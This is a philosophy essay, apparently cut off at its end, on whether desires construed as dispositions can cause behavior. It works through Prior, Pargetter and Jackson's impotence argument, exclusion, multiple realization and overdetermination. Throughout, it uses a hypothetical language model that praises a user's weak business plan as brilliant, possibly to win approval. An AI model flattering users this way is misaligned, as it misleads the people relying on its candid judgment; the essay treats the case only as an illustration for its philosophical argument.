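# Can a Desire Cause Behavior if It Is Only a Disposition? Dispositions, Their Bases and Neural Networks

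## Dispositions, their bases and desires

People explain others' behavior by citing their desires. On one widely held theory, a desire is a disposition to act in ways that would bring about what is desired. But some philosophers doubt that dispositions cause anything. A dropped glass shatters because of the way its molecules hold together, so they conclude that its fragility, if it is anything over and above the molecules, does not cause the shattering. If desires are dispositions, the same reasoning suggests that they may not cause behavior either.

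The question now comes up about machines as well as people. Suppose a conversational AI model tells a user that their weak business plan is brilliant. One observer says that the model wants the user's approval. Another replies that the model contains only weights (numbers set during training) and activations (numbers computed as it runs), and that these produced every word. Does this reply refute the claim that the model wants approval?

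Few people who think of desires as dispositions mean that a model's desire for approval is an extra ingredient working alongside the arithmetic. Pointing out that the model only does arithmetic therefore doesn't refute their claim that it wants approval. A neuroscientist could similarly point out that a flatterer's brain is only neurons firing, and few would conclude that people never praise a boss because they want to be liked. But the model may want approval, in whatever sense a model can, without that desire causing any of its behavior. Working out what would settle this question requires some vocabulary, most of it from the study of dispositions in general.

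### Dispositions and what underlies them

A disposition is a property that something has if it would respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. Sugar, for example, is soluble, meaning it would dissolve if someone put it in water. The circumstance that prompts the response is called the stimulus (here, being put in water), and the response is called the manifestation (dissolving). A lump of sugar is soluble even if it never dissolves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes this as odd, since two objects can differ in their dispositions even if they never behave differently.

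Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all held that having a disposition just means that the thing would give a certain response if it met a certain stimulus. But a glass in thick packing would survive a knock, and most people would still call it fragile. The packing masks the disposition. C. B. Martin imagined a dead cable wired to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. The cable would carry current if touched, even though it lacks the disposition to do so while it is dead. Philosophers have since proposed several repairs, and none has won general agreement. The packed glass matters more for desires than the cable does, because other desires can mask a desire. A man who longs to shout at his manager may never do so because he also wants to keep his job.

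In a 1982 paper that still frames the debate, Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson defined the causal basis of a disposition as the property that, together with the stimulus, is causally sufficient for the manifestation. The basis of sugar's disposition to dissolve is the way its molecules bind to one another in a crystal. When a disposition is probabilistic, the basis need only be sufficient for the relevant chance of the manifestation. This matters for language models because they usually pick each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same model may flatter in one reply and not in another when given the same question.

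Many philosophers think that a causal basis must ultimately be a categorical property, one that does not consist in how a thing would respond to something. The roundness of a plate is a typical example. But categorical properties are harder to distinguish from dispositions than they first appear. D. H. Mellor argued in 1974 that anyone who correctly counted a triangle's corners would get three, so even having a shape seems to imply something about what would happen under certain conditions. It is also open to doubt whether a network's weights are categorical.

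A coat is waterproof if it has some property or other that keeps water out. This makes being waterproof a second-order property, the property of having some other property that fits a description. A waxed jacket and a rubber boot keep water out through different properties. Philosophers call it multiple realization when one disposition has different causal bases in different things. Fragility is another example, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some objects are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because the bonds between their molecules are weak.

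Prior and Jackson concluded that dispositions in general are second-order properties, distinct from their bases. David Armstrong held that a disposition is the same property as its basis under another name. The observer who credits the weights with causing all the behavior is relying on Prior and Jackson's view, or something close to it. If Armstrong is right, crediting the basis also credits the disposition.

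### Two things "because" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) uses two examples to show that a cause produces its effect in virtue of some of its properties and not others. In the first, a square paperweight dropped into soft clay leaves a dent. The dent's shape depends on the paperweight's shape and its depth on the paperweight's mass, but the paperweight's color makes no difference. In the second, a soprano's high note shatters a glass. The word she sings may have a meaning, but the glass would still have broken if she had sung nonsense at that pitch.

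Suppose someone says that a walker's feet stayed dry because her boots were waterproof. This is true and informative, since her feet would have got wet in boots that weren't waterproof, but a layer of rubber kept the water out. Being waterproof is causally relevant, meaning that it can properly be mentioned in a causal explanation of the event. Causal efficacy is a stronger condition. A property is efficacious if the cause produces its effect in virtue of that property, and having a layer of rubber is a better candidate for this than being waterproof.

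Many writers use "causally relevant" and "causally efficacious" interchangeably. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit distinguished them in papers of 1988 and 1990, where they reserved efficacy for physical properties and gave mental properties a relevance that depends on the physical properties realizing them. To some philosophers this seems to concede defeat, since mental properties still don't produce behavior. But the distinction does show how two people who agree about all the engineering could argue indefinitely about the flattering model. One may be asserting that the model's wish for approval is relevant to its reply while the other denies that the wish is efficacious, and both could be right.

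### Desire as a disposition to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is that desires are dispositions to act. In the theory's simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. This definition counts too many dispositions as desires, since a woman with a stutter is disposed to act so as to stutter but does not want to. The usual solution is to add belief to the definition, so that a person who wants a mango is disposed to do whatever she believes will get her one, whether that means going to the fridge or asking a friend.

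Robert Stalnaker stated the theory compactly in 1984, and *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) uses his statement as its model of the view. On his account, a person who desires something is "disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about" if all her beliefs were true. A person who believes something is disposed to act in ways that would tend to get her what she desires if that belief and her others were true. Each definition deliberately uses the other's term, which explains why a desire shows in behavior so irregularly.

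Knowing that someone wants to stay dry is not enough to tell us what she will do. If she believes that it is raining, she takes her umbrella. If she believes that the umbrella is broken, she may wait indoors, and if she wants even more to catch a train, she runs out and gets soaked. Her desire is not tied to a single action in the way that solubility is tied to dissolving. An observer therefore has to attribute beliefs and desires to her together, then check the whole set against what she would do in many situations.

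This makes the claim about approval partly testable. A single flattering reply could come from a mere habit of praise or from a disposition to win approval by whatever means the model's information favored. A model with only the habit, which would be like the stutter, would praise everyone. A model with the disposition would become blunt with a user who had said that he despises compliments and trusts only harsh critics.

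The theory has well-known difficulties. Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and whose nerves then dispose her to serve that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will bring about a double fault, but she does not desire one. A variant of the theory addresses this case by counting a state as a desire only if its function is to produce action. Another difficulty is that no action could serve some desires, such as the wish never to have been born. Defenders may reply that these are wishes and not true desires.

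The theory doesn't require any particular inner structure, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think it extends to some AI systems. Their main example is a population of simulated characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 by connecting a language model to a written memory. One character's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character went around its simulated town, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like, and their answers shaped the party. Some dispositionalists set stricter conditions. Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system without experiences could at best be a borderline believer.

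The dispositional theory of desire has two main rivals. Representationalists hold that to desire something is to have a stored representation of it that plays the right role. Timothy Schroeder, developing an idea of Fred Dretske's, holds that to want something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, which even a creature that can neither move nor feel could do. The doubt about causation is most serious for the dispositional theory, because a disposition looks more like a summary of what would happen, while a stored representation or a learning mechanism at least looks like something that could cause other things to happen.

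### Why think that desires are causes?

One could escape the doubt by denying that desires cause anything, as many philosophers did in the 1950s. Under Wittgenstein's influence, they held that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a pattern of sensible conduct. They thought this differed in kind from causal explanation, such as explaining a kettle's whistle by the behavior of gases under pressure. Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" changed that. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a later chapter on the episode, credits Davidson with the main role in overturning the consensus.

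Davidson began with what he called a primary reason, which pairs a favorable attitude, such as a desire, with a belief. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants light and believes the switch will give it. Suppose a man visits his aunt in hospital. He is fond of her and believes a visit will cheer her up. He also wants to inherit her house and believes a visit will help. Each pair of attitudes makes the visit reasonable from his point of view. Yet he may have gone out of fondness alone, even though he also wanted the house.

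The visit fits his greed as well as his fondness, so fit alone cannot make it true that he went out of fondness. According to Davidson, it is true because the fondness caused the visit and the greed did not. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes the central passage, where Davidson observes that a person can have a reason and do what it favors, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* makes the strong claim that when an agent has several reasons and acts on one, only causation distinguishes that one from the others.

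As Speaks reads it, the argument rests mainly on the lack of a real alternative, so a philosopher with another account of the "because" could still resist it. It is also not enough for a desire and belief to cause a movement if the movement is to be intentional. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally. They must cause it in the right way, and it has proved difficult to say what that way is.

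Davidson also answered the objection that dispositions such as desires cannot be causes because they are states, and only events can be causes. He replied that people often cite states as causes, as when they say a plate broke because it had a crack, and that the onset of a desire is an event. The reply is reasonable, but a crack is a feature of the plate's structure, closer to a causal basis than to a disposition, so the example does not answer someone who thinks that only the basis causes behavior.

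Davidson held that whether one event causes another does not depend on how the events are described. His critics, whose case the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, answered that a desire might then cause an action, but not in virtue of being a desire, just as a soprano's word can break a glass without its meaning making any difference. Davidson rejected the idea that causes work in virtue of their properties, so he did not accept the question in that form.

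Even with these limits, his argument implies that we should ask what produced the flattering model's praise. The praise is consistent with a wish for approval, a wish to keep the user cheerful, or no wish at all, if the model is only continuing the text as people who comment on friends' business plans tend to. We can't choose among these explanations without knowing the cause, and the observer who points to the weights and activations is at least looking for it in the right place.

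### Weights, activations and standing desires

A neural network is a large collection of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and passes on the total, often after a small adjustment such as turning any negative total into zero. Suppose a unit that makes this adjustment receives 3 and 2 over connections with weights 0.5 and −1. The total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the unit passes on 0. If the second weight were 0.25, the unit would pass on 2. The temporary values that units pass on are called activations.

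A language model turns text into numbers, runs them through many layers of calculations, and produces a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training starts with roughly random weights, compares the model's predictions with real text, and repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds adjust the weights to make replies that people rate highly more likely. Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, while its activations change with every input.

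A neural network's storage is usually distributed. What it has learned about Paris, for example, is spread across a great many weights, each of which also helps to store other things. The same is presumably true of whatever makes a model flatter people. Saying that the weights caused the flattery is therefore less informative than it sounds, just as it would be to say that a person's brain caused hers. It identifies the whole network, but not the feature of it that led the model to give praise instead of a candid opinion.

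Where a desire would be in such a system depends on whether it is standing or occurrent. A person has a standing desire even while it is idle, whereas an occurrent desire is active at the moment. Someone who wants new skates for three months has a standing desire the whole time, even while asleep, and an occurrent one when she stops at a shop window. Some philosophers count only occurrent desires as real desires and treat standing ones as dispositions to produce them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that standing desires can explain things in their own right. For example, a woman's standing desire to try new teas can explain why a new tin catches her eye.

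Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a neural network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and standing ones in its weights. He makes this suggestion in two parenthetical remarks and does not argue for it. He calls the standing kind "dispositional," which can mislead, since on Stalnaker's theory an occurrent desire is also a disposition.

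Standing desires are not always stored in a network's weights, though that is a natural first guess because weights persist and activations come and go. The party-planning character's goal was in a written description outside the network, which the program fed to the language model when it was time to plan. That goal persisted, often idle, without being in the model's weights or, between calls, in its activations. Likewise, a user who opens a conversation by asking for encouragement gives the model an aim that lasts for the whole exchange without changing any weights. And in many networks every weight takes part in every computation, so if a standing desire can be idle there, that cannot mean the weights storing it are idle.

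Calling a desire "encoded" also does not settle whether it causes behavior. Suppose a standing wish for approval is encoded in the assistant's weights. The wish might be a certain arrangement of those weights, in which case an observer who says the weights caused the flattery is also saying, without noticing, that the wish caused it. Or the arrangement might be only the causal basis of the wish, and the wish a further property of the model. We can then ask what the wish contributes to the flattery.

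## A fragile glass: the argument that dispositions do no causal work

A glass falls from a table and breaks on a tiled floor. It was fragile, and the bonds between its molecules were of a kind that gives way under a sharp knock. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, argued that the bonding helped to cause the breaking and the fragility did not. They defended three claims. The Causal Thesis is that every disposition has a causal basis. The Distinctness Thesis is that a disposition and its basis are different properties. The Impotence Thesis, which they derived from the other two, is that dispositions cause nothing. Applied to the glass, the derivation goes like this:

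1. The glass's fragility has a causal basis, namely the way its molecules bond.
2. Its fragility is a different property from the bonding.
3. Given the knock, the bonding is sufficient for the breaking, as far as the glass's own properties are concerned.
4. No event has two operative sufficient conditions.
5. So the glass's fragility does nothing to bring about the breaking.

Step 4 needs the word "operative" because fragility is also sufficient for breaking, in the sense that a fragile glass will break if it is knocked hard enough. An operative condition produces the effect and doesn't merely guarantee it. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, illustrates the difference with an example of Ned Block's in which a metal rod heats up and sets off a bomb. In this metal, thermal and electrical conductivity always rise together, so a rise in either guarantees the explosion. But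 the bomb went off because the rod conducted heat, and its electrical conductivity played no part. Prior and her colleagues thought fragility was like the rod's electrical conductivity. Once the bonding has explained the breaking, they wrote, "there is nothing left for any other properties of the object to do."

### Why fragility has a basis and is not the same as its basis

Prior and her colleagues argued for the Causal Thesis by assuming that determinism is true, meaning that the state of the world at one moment fixes what happens next. Whether an object will break when someone knocks it is then settled in advance. If it won't break, it isn't fragile. If it will, something about the situation just beforehand is enough to produce the break, and that is the basis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this argument doesn't show that the basis is distinct from the fragility.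 The Distinctness Thesis therefore needs its own support, and Prior and her colleagues gave two arguments for it.

One argument relies on multiple realization. A window pane may be fragile because of a certain kind of molecular bonding, and an old shellac record because of a certain crystalline structure. If fragility were identical to both, the bonding and the crystalline structure would be the same property, which they are not.

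The other argument comes from Saul Kripke's work on names. "The Eiffel Tower" picks out the same object even when we talk about how things might have been, whereas "the tallest structure in Paris" would have picked out a different structure if someone had built a taller one. Kripke called expressions like "the Eiffel Tower" rigid. If two rigid expressions name the same thing, they could not have named different things, since a thing cannot be different from itself. Prior and her colleagues took both "fragility" and the name of a type of bonding to be rigid. But with different laws of nature, a different kind of bonding might have made things break when knocked. There could therefore have been fragile objects without the actual kind of bonding, so fragility and that bonding are two properties.

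An opponent might reply that heat once seemed separable from molecular motion but turned out not to be. Kripke's explanation was that people who think they are imagining heat without molecular motion are really imagining something else that produces the same sensation. Perhaps we are likewise imagining only something that resembles fragility. Prior and her colleagues answered that a feeling of warmth is a sign of heat and could be produced by something else, whereas breaking when knocked is part of what fragility is.

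Bucknell (2015), in a thesis also called *Dispositions*, objects that breaking is only a sign of fragility too. He uses a case that Prior and her colleagues devised, in which a demon dislikes a cup of toughened glass and will destroy it with lightning if anyone knocks it over. The cup would break if knocked over, but it isn't fragile. Prior and her colleagues replied that being destroyed by lightning is the wrong way to break. Bucknell answers that something can then show every outward sign of fragility without being fragile, just as something can feel hot without being hot.

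His objection refutes the simplest definition of fragility. But a better definition would probably still describe how a thing breaks and leave open what it is made of. Things could then meet the definition without having the bonding that glass actually has, so the argument for distinctness would still hold.

### From the glass to a desire

Taken alone, the Causal Thesis seems to support the view that desires are inner causes. Gilbert Ryle held that to attribute a desire to someone is only to predict what they would do in various circumstances, not to describe their inner state. Petersson (1999), writing in Swedish, uses the 1982 paper to argue against him. Someone who calls an object brittle claims to know something about its inner nature as well as predicting what it will do. If desires are dispositions, someone who attributes a desire should also be saying something about the person's inner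 state. But given the Distinctness Thesis, that state is not the desire.

Take the woman who wants to stay dry, believes that it is raining and picks up her umbrella:

1. Her desire to stay dry has a causal basis, presumably some state of her brain.
2. The desire is a different property from that brain state, since people whose brains differ can want the same thing.
3. Together with the basis of her belief that it is raining, the brain state is sufficient for her to pick up the umbrella, as far as her own properties are concerned.
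4. No event has two operative sufficient conditions.
5. So her desire does nothing to bring about her picking up the umbrella.

Step 3 has to mention her belief, which is also a disposition on Robert Stalnaker's account. So if the argument works, neither her belief nor her desire causes anything, and only their bases have effects.

The same argument applies to the model that praises a weak business plan. If it wants approval, the basis of that desire is some feature of its weights and activations. Multiple realization seems likely here, since two models with different designs could both seek approval without sharing a single weight. Models choose their words partly at random, but this changes little, because the basis already fixes the chance of praise and the desire would add nothing to it.

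Jaegwon Kim raised the same problem for mental properties in general. If a physical property of someone's brain is sufficient for a movement of her arm, a distinct mental property seems to have nothing left to contribute. Philosophers call this the exclusion argument, because the physical cause excludes the mental one. McKitrick quotes Kim applying the same reasoning to a cape that provokes a bull. If the cape's color is the full cause of the bull's charging, he wrote, its provocativeness has no further causal work to do. Many philosophers think mental properties are second-order properties, like provocativeness and fragility. For them, Kim's argument about minds is nearly the same as the argument about the glass.

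Kim supported his version of step 3 with the general claim that any physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Prior and her colleagues did not need this claim, because they defined a causal basis as something sufficient for the manifestation, which is also why their critics have mostly not disputed step 3. They also drew a different conclusion from Kim's. They accepted that dispositions do nothing, whereas Kim, according to *Overdetermination and Elimination*, inferred from the sufficiency of physical causes that mental properties reduce to physical ones. On his reasoning, if it is incredible that wanting to stay dry has no effect on what people do, we should doubt that the desire is distinct from its basis.

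### Identifying the disposition with its basis

David Armstrong and J. L. Mackie both held that a disposition is the same property as its basis. Armstrong argued that fragility is by definition whatever property makes things break when someone knocks them. Scientists have found that in glass this property is a type of bonding, so the fragility of glass is that bonding. Similarly, a detective who uses "the thief" to mean whoever took the ring may discover that the thief is the butler. If Armstrong is right, step 2 is false.

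On this view "fragility" is not rigid. Like "the tallest structure in Paris", it could have picked out something else, and it would have done so if a different property had made things break. Armstrong therefore called the identity contingent, and Kripke's point about rigid expressions doesn't apply to it. Prior later argued that words for properties must be rigid, because otherwise we could not identify the same individual in different possible situations. Bucknell finds this unconvincing. As Kripke noted, when we ask what would have happened to a particular table in other circumstances, we stipulate that we are talking about that table and don't have to find it by its properties.

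Multiple realization is a harder problem for Armstrong. He can say that fragility is one property in glass and another in shellac. Kim said something similar about pain, comparing it to jade, which looks like a single mineral but is two, jadeite and nephrite. Bucknell extends the comparison to fragility. On this view, though, there is no one property that all fragile things share. That may not matter much for glass and shellac, but it matters more for desires. We constantly rely on generalizations such as "people who want to stay dry carry umbrellas," and they work for people whose brains differ in many ways. Their success would be surprising if wanting to stay dry were several unrelated properties that share a name.

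One could instead identify fragility with a disjunctive property, such as having this bonding or that crystalline structure or some other basis. David Lewis thought that dispositions were "too disjunctive and too extrinsic to occupy any causal role." McKitrick replies that some properties only sound disjunctive. Being a cat is the same as being a female cat or a male cat, yet cats form a natural group. Opiates differ in chemical structure, but they all relieve pain by binding to the same receptors in the brain. She concedes that other dispositions are less unified. A thing might provoke a bull by being red, by smelling of blood or by moving in a certain way, and it is hard to believe that one causal law covers all such things. Nobody knows whether the various bases of a single desire, in different people or in a person and a neural network, are more like the opiates or the things that provoke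 a bull.

Even if the bases form a natural group, the disjunctive property is still a different property from the bonding. The bonding alone was sufficient for the glass to break, so step 4 would exclude the disjunctive property just as it excludes fragility.

### Identifying this glass's fragility with this glass's bonding

Stephen Mumford proposed a more modest identity. He distinguished fragility in general, a type that many things share, from this particular glass's fragility, which is a token, or instance, of that type. In his view, a disposition and its basis are distinct types, but each instance of the disposition is identical to an instance of its basis. The fragility of this window pane is its bonding, and the fragility of that record is its crystalline structure, but it doesn't follow that bonding and crystalline structure are the same property. On this view, the woman's wanting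 to stay dry this morning is a certain state of her brain this morning, and it causes whatever that state causes.

Prior complained that she could not see what an "instance" was supposed to be here, or how one thing could be an instance of both fragility and bonding if they are different properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Kripke's own argument, against theories that identify minds with brains, applied to instances as much as to types. Mumford denied that the argument would work against his view but said little about why.

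McKitrick objects to treating instances of different properties as identical. Suppose a crude scale lights up whenever a package weighs more than 20 pounds, and someone puts a 21-pound package on it. If the package's weighing 21 pounds is the same instance as its weighing more than 20, then by the same reasoning it is also the same instance as its weighing less than 30. Since that instance made the light come on, it follows, absurdly, that the package's weighing less than 30 pounds made the light come on. A defender of instances can reply that the instance had this effect because it was an instance of weighing more than 20 pounds. But this raises again the question of which general property mattered, and the identity of instances doesn't answer it. For the umbrella, the parallel question is whether the woman's brain state caused her to pick it up because it was a desire to stay dry or only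 because of its physical properties.

Another objection is that an instance of fragility can outlast an instance of bonding, so the two can't be identical. Bradley Rives argued in 2005 that if someone replaced some of a vase's atoms with exactly similar ones, the vase would keep the same instance of fragility but have a different instance of bonding. The same would apply to a person who wants a house by the sea for twenty years while the molecules in her brain are replaced. Bucknell replies that Rives assumes what he needs to prove, namely that the vase keeps the same instance of fragility. The vase itself survives the change, but a thing can survive the loss of many of its properties.

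A harder problem arises when one object has two bases for the same disposition at once. Mackie noticed that a piece of cloth can absorb water both into its fibers and into the spaces between them. Its absorbency can't be identical to both the structure of the fibers and the structure of the weave, since these are different.

Similarly, suppose that training gave a language model two separate mechanisms for seeking approval, one active in English conversations and the other in French ones. If the model has a single wish for approval, the wish can't be identical to each mechanism. It can't be the two mechanisms combined either, if a combination counts as a cause only when both parts contribute, because then the wish would not cause the model's behavior in an English conversation, where the French mechanism does nothing. Anyone willing to say that the model has two wishes, one for each mechanism,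 could have divided fragility into fragility-in-glass and fragility-in-shellac at the start, and would not have needed to talk about instances.

### Letting both properties be causes

Given these difficulties, one could instead accept that the disposition and its basis are distinct and reject step 4. Suppose two children throw rocks at a window, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. Philosophers call the breaking overdetermined. Schaffer, in *Overdetermining Causes*, argues that each throw is a cause of the breaking in its own right. He also thinks overdetermination is common. When a single large rock breaks a window, its left half would have been enough, and so would its right half. If each half is an operative sufficient condition, then step 4 is false even in ordinary cases.

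But the halves of a rock are a poor model for a disposition and its basis. Either half could have hit the window without the other, whereas a glass can't be fragile without something that makes it fragile. This difference may help defenders of dispositions. Overdetermination usually seems suspicious because it requires a coincidence, such as two children throwing at the same moment. It would be incredible if every human action had two independent causes that always happened to arrive together. But a desire and its basis are not independent, so their occurring together is no coincidence. *Overdetermination and Elimination* uses "weak overdetermination" for cases in which an effect has two distinct causes at the same time, each sufficient but not independently of the other. Kim has to assume that weak overdetermination never happens, and it isn't obvious what would be wrong with it.

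Bernstein (2016) argues in *Overdetermination Underdetermined* that this defense achieves less than its supporters suppose, because distinguishing harmless kinds of overdetermination from coincidental ones still leaves them with nearly everything they had to explain before. This seems right, at least about desires. We may be able to explain why a desire always comes with a basis and still not know what the desire does.

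Rives gave a version of the argument for impotence that doesn't need step 4. As Bucknell sets it out, the causal powers that make fragility the property it is are only some of the powers that come with the bonding, so a complete list of what the glass can do needn't mention its fragility. We then shouldn't count fragility as an additional cause, by Occam's razor, the rule against assuming more than an explanation requires. Schaffer's rock doesn't answer this, because Rives can allow that an event could have two sufficient causes and still say we have no reason to believe in the second one.

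But Rives's starting point can also be used to defend dispositions. If the powers of fragility are some of the powers of the bonding, then fragility has powers, even if they needn't be listed separately. Bucknell makes a related criticism, that Rives identifies properties by the causal powers they give to things and then concludes that dispositions give things none. Rives considers this problem and says that properties need only potentially contribute powers, and that in some circumstances the disposition may contribute them. Bucknell thinks this gives up the thesis that dispositions are impotent.

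McKitrick attacks the idea behind step 4, that if some set of properties is sufficient for an effect, no other property is efficacious in producing it. She calls this the exclusion principle. Suppose a crimson cape provokes a bull. Because the cape is crimson, it is also red and colored. According to the principle, at most one of these three properties can have been efficacious. She sees no good way to choose which one, and she doesn't think this is merely because we lack information. One could say that only the most basic physical properties ever cause anything, but then no property we can see or feel would cause anything.

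She makes the same point with the scale. The package weighed 21 pounds and also weighed more than 20, and it seems odd to insist that only one of these properties made the light come on. On her working account, a property can be efficacious if it belongs to a minimally sufficient set, which is a set of properties that, given the laws of nature, is enough to produce the effect but would not be enough if any of them were removed. Weighing 21 pounds belongs to one such set and weighing more than 20 pounds belongs to another. The account allows an effect to have more than one such set. So the bonding and the knock can form one set while the fragility and the knock form another, and both the glass's bonding and its fragility can be efficacious.

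This is a good reply, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that her working account, as she admits, counts too many properties as causes. A refrigerator might hum and also have the odd property that, if it hums, it cools its contents. Together these two properties guarantee that the food gets cold, so the humming belongs to a minimally sufficient set, even though it obviously doesn't cool anything. Until someone adds the further restriction the account needs, we can't be sure that it will count dispositions as causes. One proposed restriction would exclude any property defined by the effect it is supposed to produce.

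The other weakness is that weighing more than 20 pounds is a less specific version of weighing 21, while fragility is not obviously a less specific version of a type of bonding. Anything that weighs 21 pounds must weigh more than 20, whatever the laws of nature are, but on the view Prior and her colleagues held, glass with the same bonding might not have been fragile under different laws. McKitrick thinks that a lawlike connection between two properties is close enough to make it unreasonable to choose between them. But the two conductivities in Block's rod also have a lawlike connection, and only the thermal conductivity set off the bomb. The package example shows at least that a sufficient property does not always exclude others, but it doesn't show that a desire is one of the properties that escape exclusion.

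### Dispositions without a distinct basis

Some philosophers reject the Causal Thesis, at least if it requires a disposition's basis to be distinct from the disposition. Their best examples come from physics. An electron is disposed to repel other electrons, and experiments have found no smaller parts in it whose arrangement could explain this. Perhaps the electron's charge just is this disposition, along with others like it. McKitrick calls a disposition with no distinct basis a bare disposition. She asks us to imagine an object that always responds in a certain way in certain circumstances, though nothing else on a nearly complete list of its properties explains the response. We would surely still say that the object was disposed to respond in that way.

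Defenders of the Causal Thesis can reply that a particle without parts could still have a categorical property of its own that gives it its dispositions, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Neil Williams. Physicists may mention only dispositions because they can study particles only by bombarding them and seeing how they react. Hoffman's *Must Dispositions Have a Basis?* defends the general principle that a physical object must have some intrinsic characteristic in virtue of which it has a disposition. Mackie had objected that two objects could share all their intrinsic properties and still differ in their dispositions.

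It is hard to argue that desires are bare dispositions, with no underlying basis. If a model's wish for approval had no basis, two models with the same weights, processing the same text in the same way, could differ in whether they wanted approval. Hardly anyone who studies these systems would take that possibility seriously, and it is about as implausible for two people with identical brains.

Bare dispositions may still indirectly support the view that desires cause behavior. If charge is a bare disposition, then either charge causes electrons to repel each other or no property of the electrons does. The second option is very hard to accept, so being a disposition would not by itself prevent a property from being a cause.

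It also becomes harder to say what causes the glass to break. Armstrong himself observed that to talk about molecular bonding is to talk about the dispositions of bonded things. If he is right, the argument that the bonding causes the breaking, rather than the fragility, can be repeated to show that the cause is something more basic than the bonding.

The same is true of a neural network. Having a weight of 0.5 means that a connection would pass on half of any number it received, which sounds like a disposition. Its basis is presumably a pattern of electric charge in a memory chip, and a different kind of chip could store the same weight differently. So if the argument shows that the wish for approval did not cause the flattery, it also shows that the weights did not cause it. Someone who denies that the model acts on a wish because "the weights did it" can't consistently rely on this argument.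 They could say that only charge and other basic physical properties cause anything, but then people's brain cells don't cause their behavior either, at least not in virtue of being brain cells.

### What a believer in efficacious desires has to give up

Rejecting the Causal Thesis does little to help someone who thinks desires cause behavior, because people and networks almost certainly have inner states that serve as bases for their desires. Rejecting the Distinctness Thesis is more promising. But if a desire is the same type of state as its basis, creatures with different bases don't share the desire, so a person and a machine could almost never want the same thing in the same sense. If instead only each instance of a desire is identical to an instance of its basis, creatures with different bases can share the desire, but we still have to say whether an instance causes behavior because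 it is a desire or because of its other properties.

Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument, and the one we can reject while giving up the least. The package on the scale gives us good reason to think that a property can be efficacious even when another property is sufficient for the effect. But anyone who rejects step 4 needs an account of efficacy that includes desires and excludes a refrigerator's humming, and McKitrick doesn't claim to have one. Without such an account, we can't tell whether the model's wish for approval helped to produce the praise, even if we know that its weights and activations were enough to produce it.

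## A sleeping pill: whether a disposition can explain what it is defined by

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium puts people to sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to bring on sleep, and they applaud. Philosophers often use the joke to criticize explanations that cite dispositions. Perhaps someone who says that a glass broke because it was fragile, or that a man ordered a beer because he wanted one, explains no more than the candidate did.

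The candidate's answer is useless because the examiners wanted to know what about opium makes people sleepy. But suppose a man falls asleep at his desk in mid-morning and a colleague wonders why. "He took a sleeping pill" is a good answer even without the chemistry, since she may have thought that he was ill or had been up all night. People usually mention desires to answer questions like hers, such as why a woman took her umbrella this morning, and not to explain why people who want to stay dry do things they expect to keep them dry.

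Still, the joke raises a doubt about causes as well as about explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. L. Mackie, David Armstrong, Ned Block and Frank Jackson all gave arguments that a disposition can't cause its manifestation because the two have a link by definition. McKitrick calls this the analyticity argument, since philosophers call a statement analytic if it is true by definition. For a sleeping pill, it goes like this:

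1. By definition, a sleep-inducing pill puts people to sleep if they take it in suitable conditions.
2. So if the pill is sleep-inducing and someone takes it in those conditions, it follows by definition that they fall asleep.
3. The link between a cause and its effect is never a matter of definition. People have to discover it, and it could have been otherwise.
4. So the pill's being sleep-inducing does not cause anyone to fall asleep.

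Unlike the exclusion argument, this one would apply even to a disposition with no separate basis, because it doesn't rely on the pill's chemistry. Step 3 comes from David Hume, and philosophers once used it to argue that desires do not cause actions. If a woman wants above all to stay dry and believes the best way is to take her umbrella, it seems to follow from what wanting and believing are that she will take it. Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, accepts that desires and actions have a link of this kind but denies that it prevents desires from being causes. He thinks Hume's principle fails for anything we define by its function.

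### Describing a cause by its effect

"The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but that doesn't stop the cause from having caused it. If the cause was a dropped cigarette, "The dropped cigarette caused the fire" is informative, although it describes the same cause in different words. McKitrick's more familiar examples are that too much sun causes sunburn and fatal accidents cause death, even though "sunburn" already mentions the cause and "fatal" the effect.

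Donald Davidson relied on this reply when he argued that reasons are causes. His critics objected that a desire might then cause an action, but not because it is a desire. Sayre-McCord adds that explanations, unlike causes, depend on how events are described. If describing the event as a desire has nothing to do with why it led to her action, it is hard to see how mentioning the desire explains the action.

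McKitrick therefore extends the reply to properties. "The property that made the glass break made the glass break" is also trivial, but that property still made the glass break. This would settle the matter if fragility were the glass's molecular bonding under another description, as Armstrong held. The reply is weaker if fragility is a second-order property, the property of having some bonding or structure that makes things break, because then the link between fragility and breaking doesn't come just from our choice of words.

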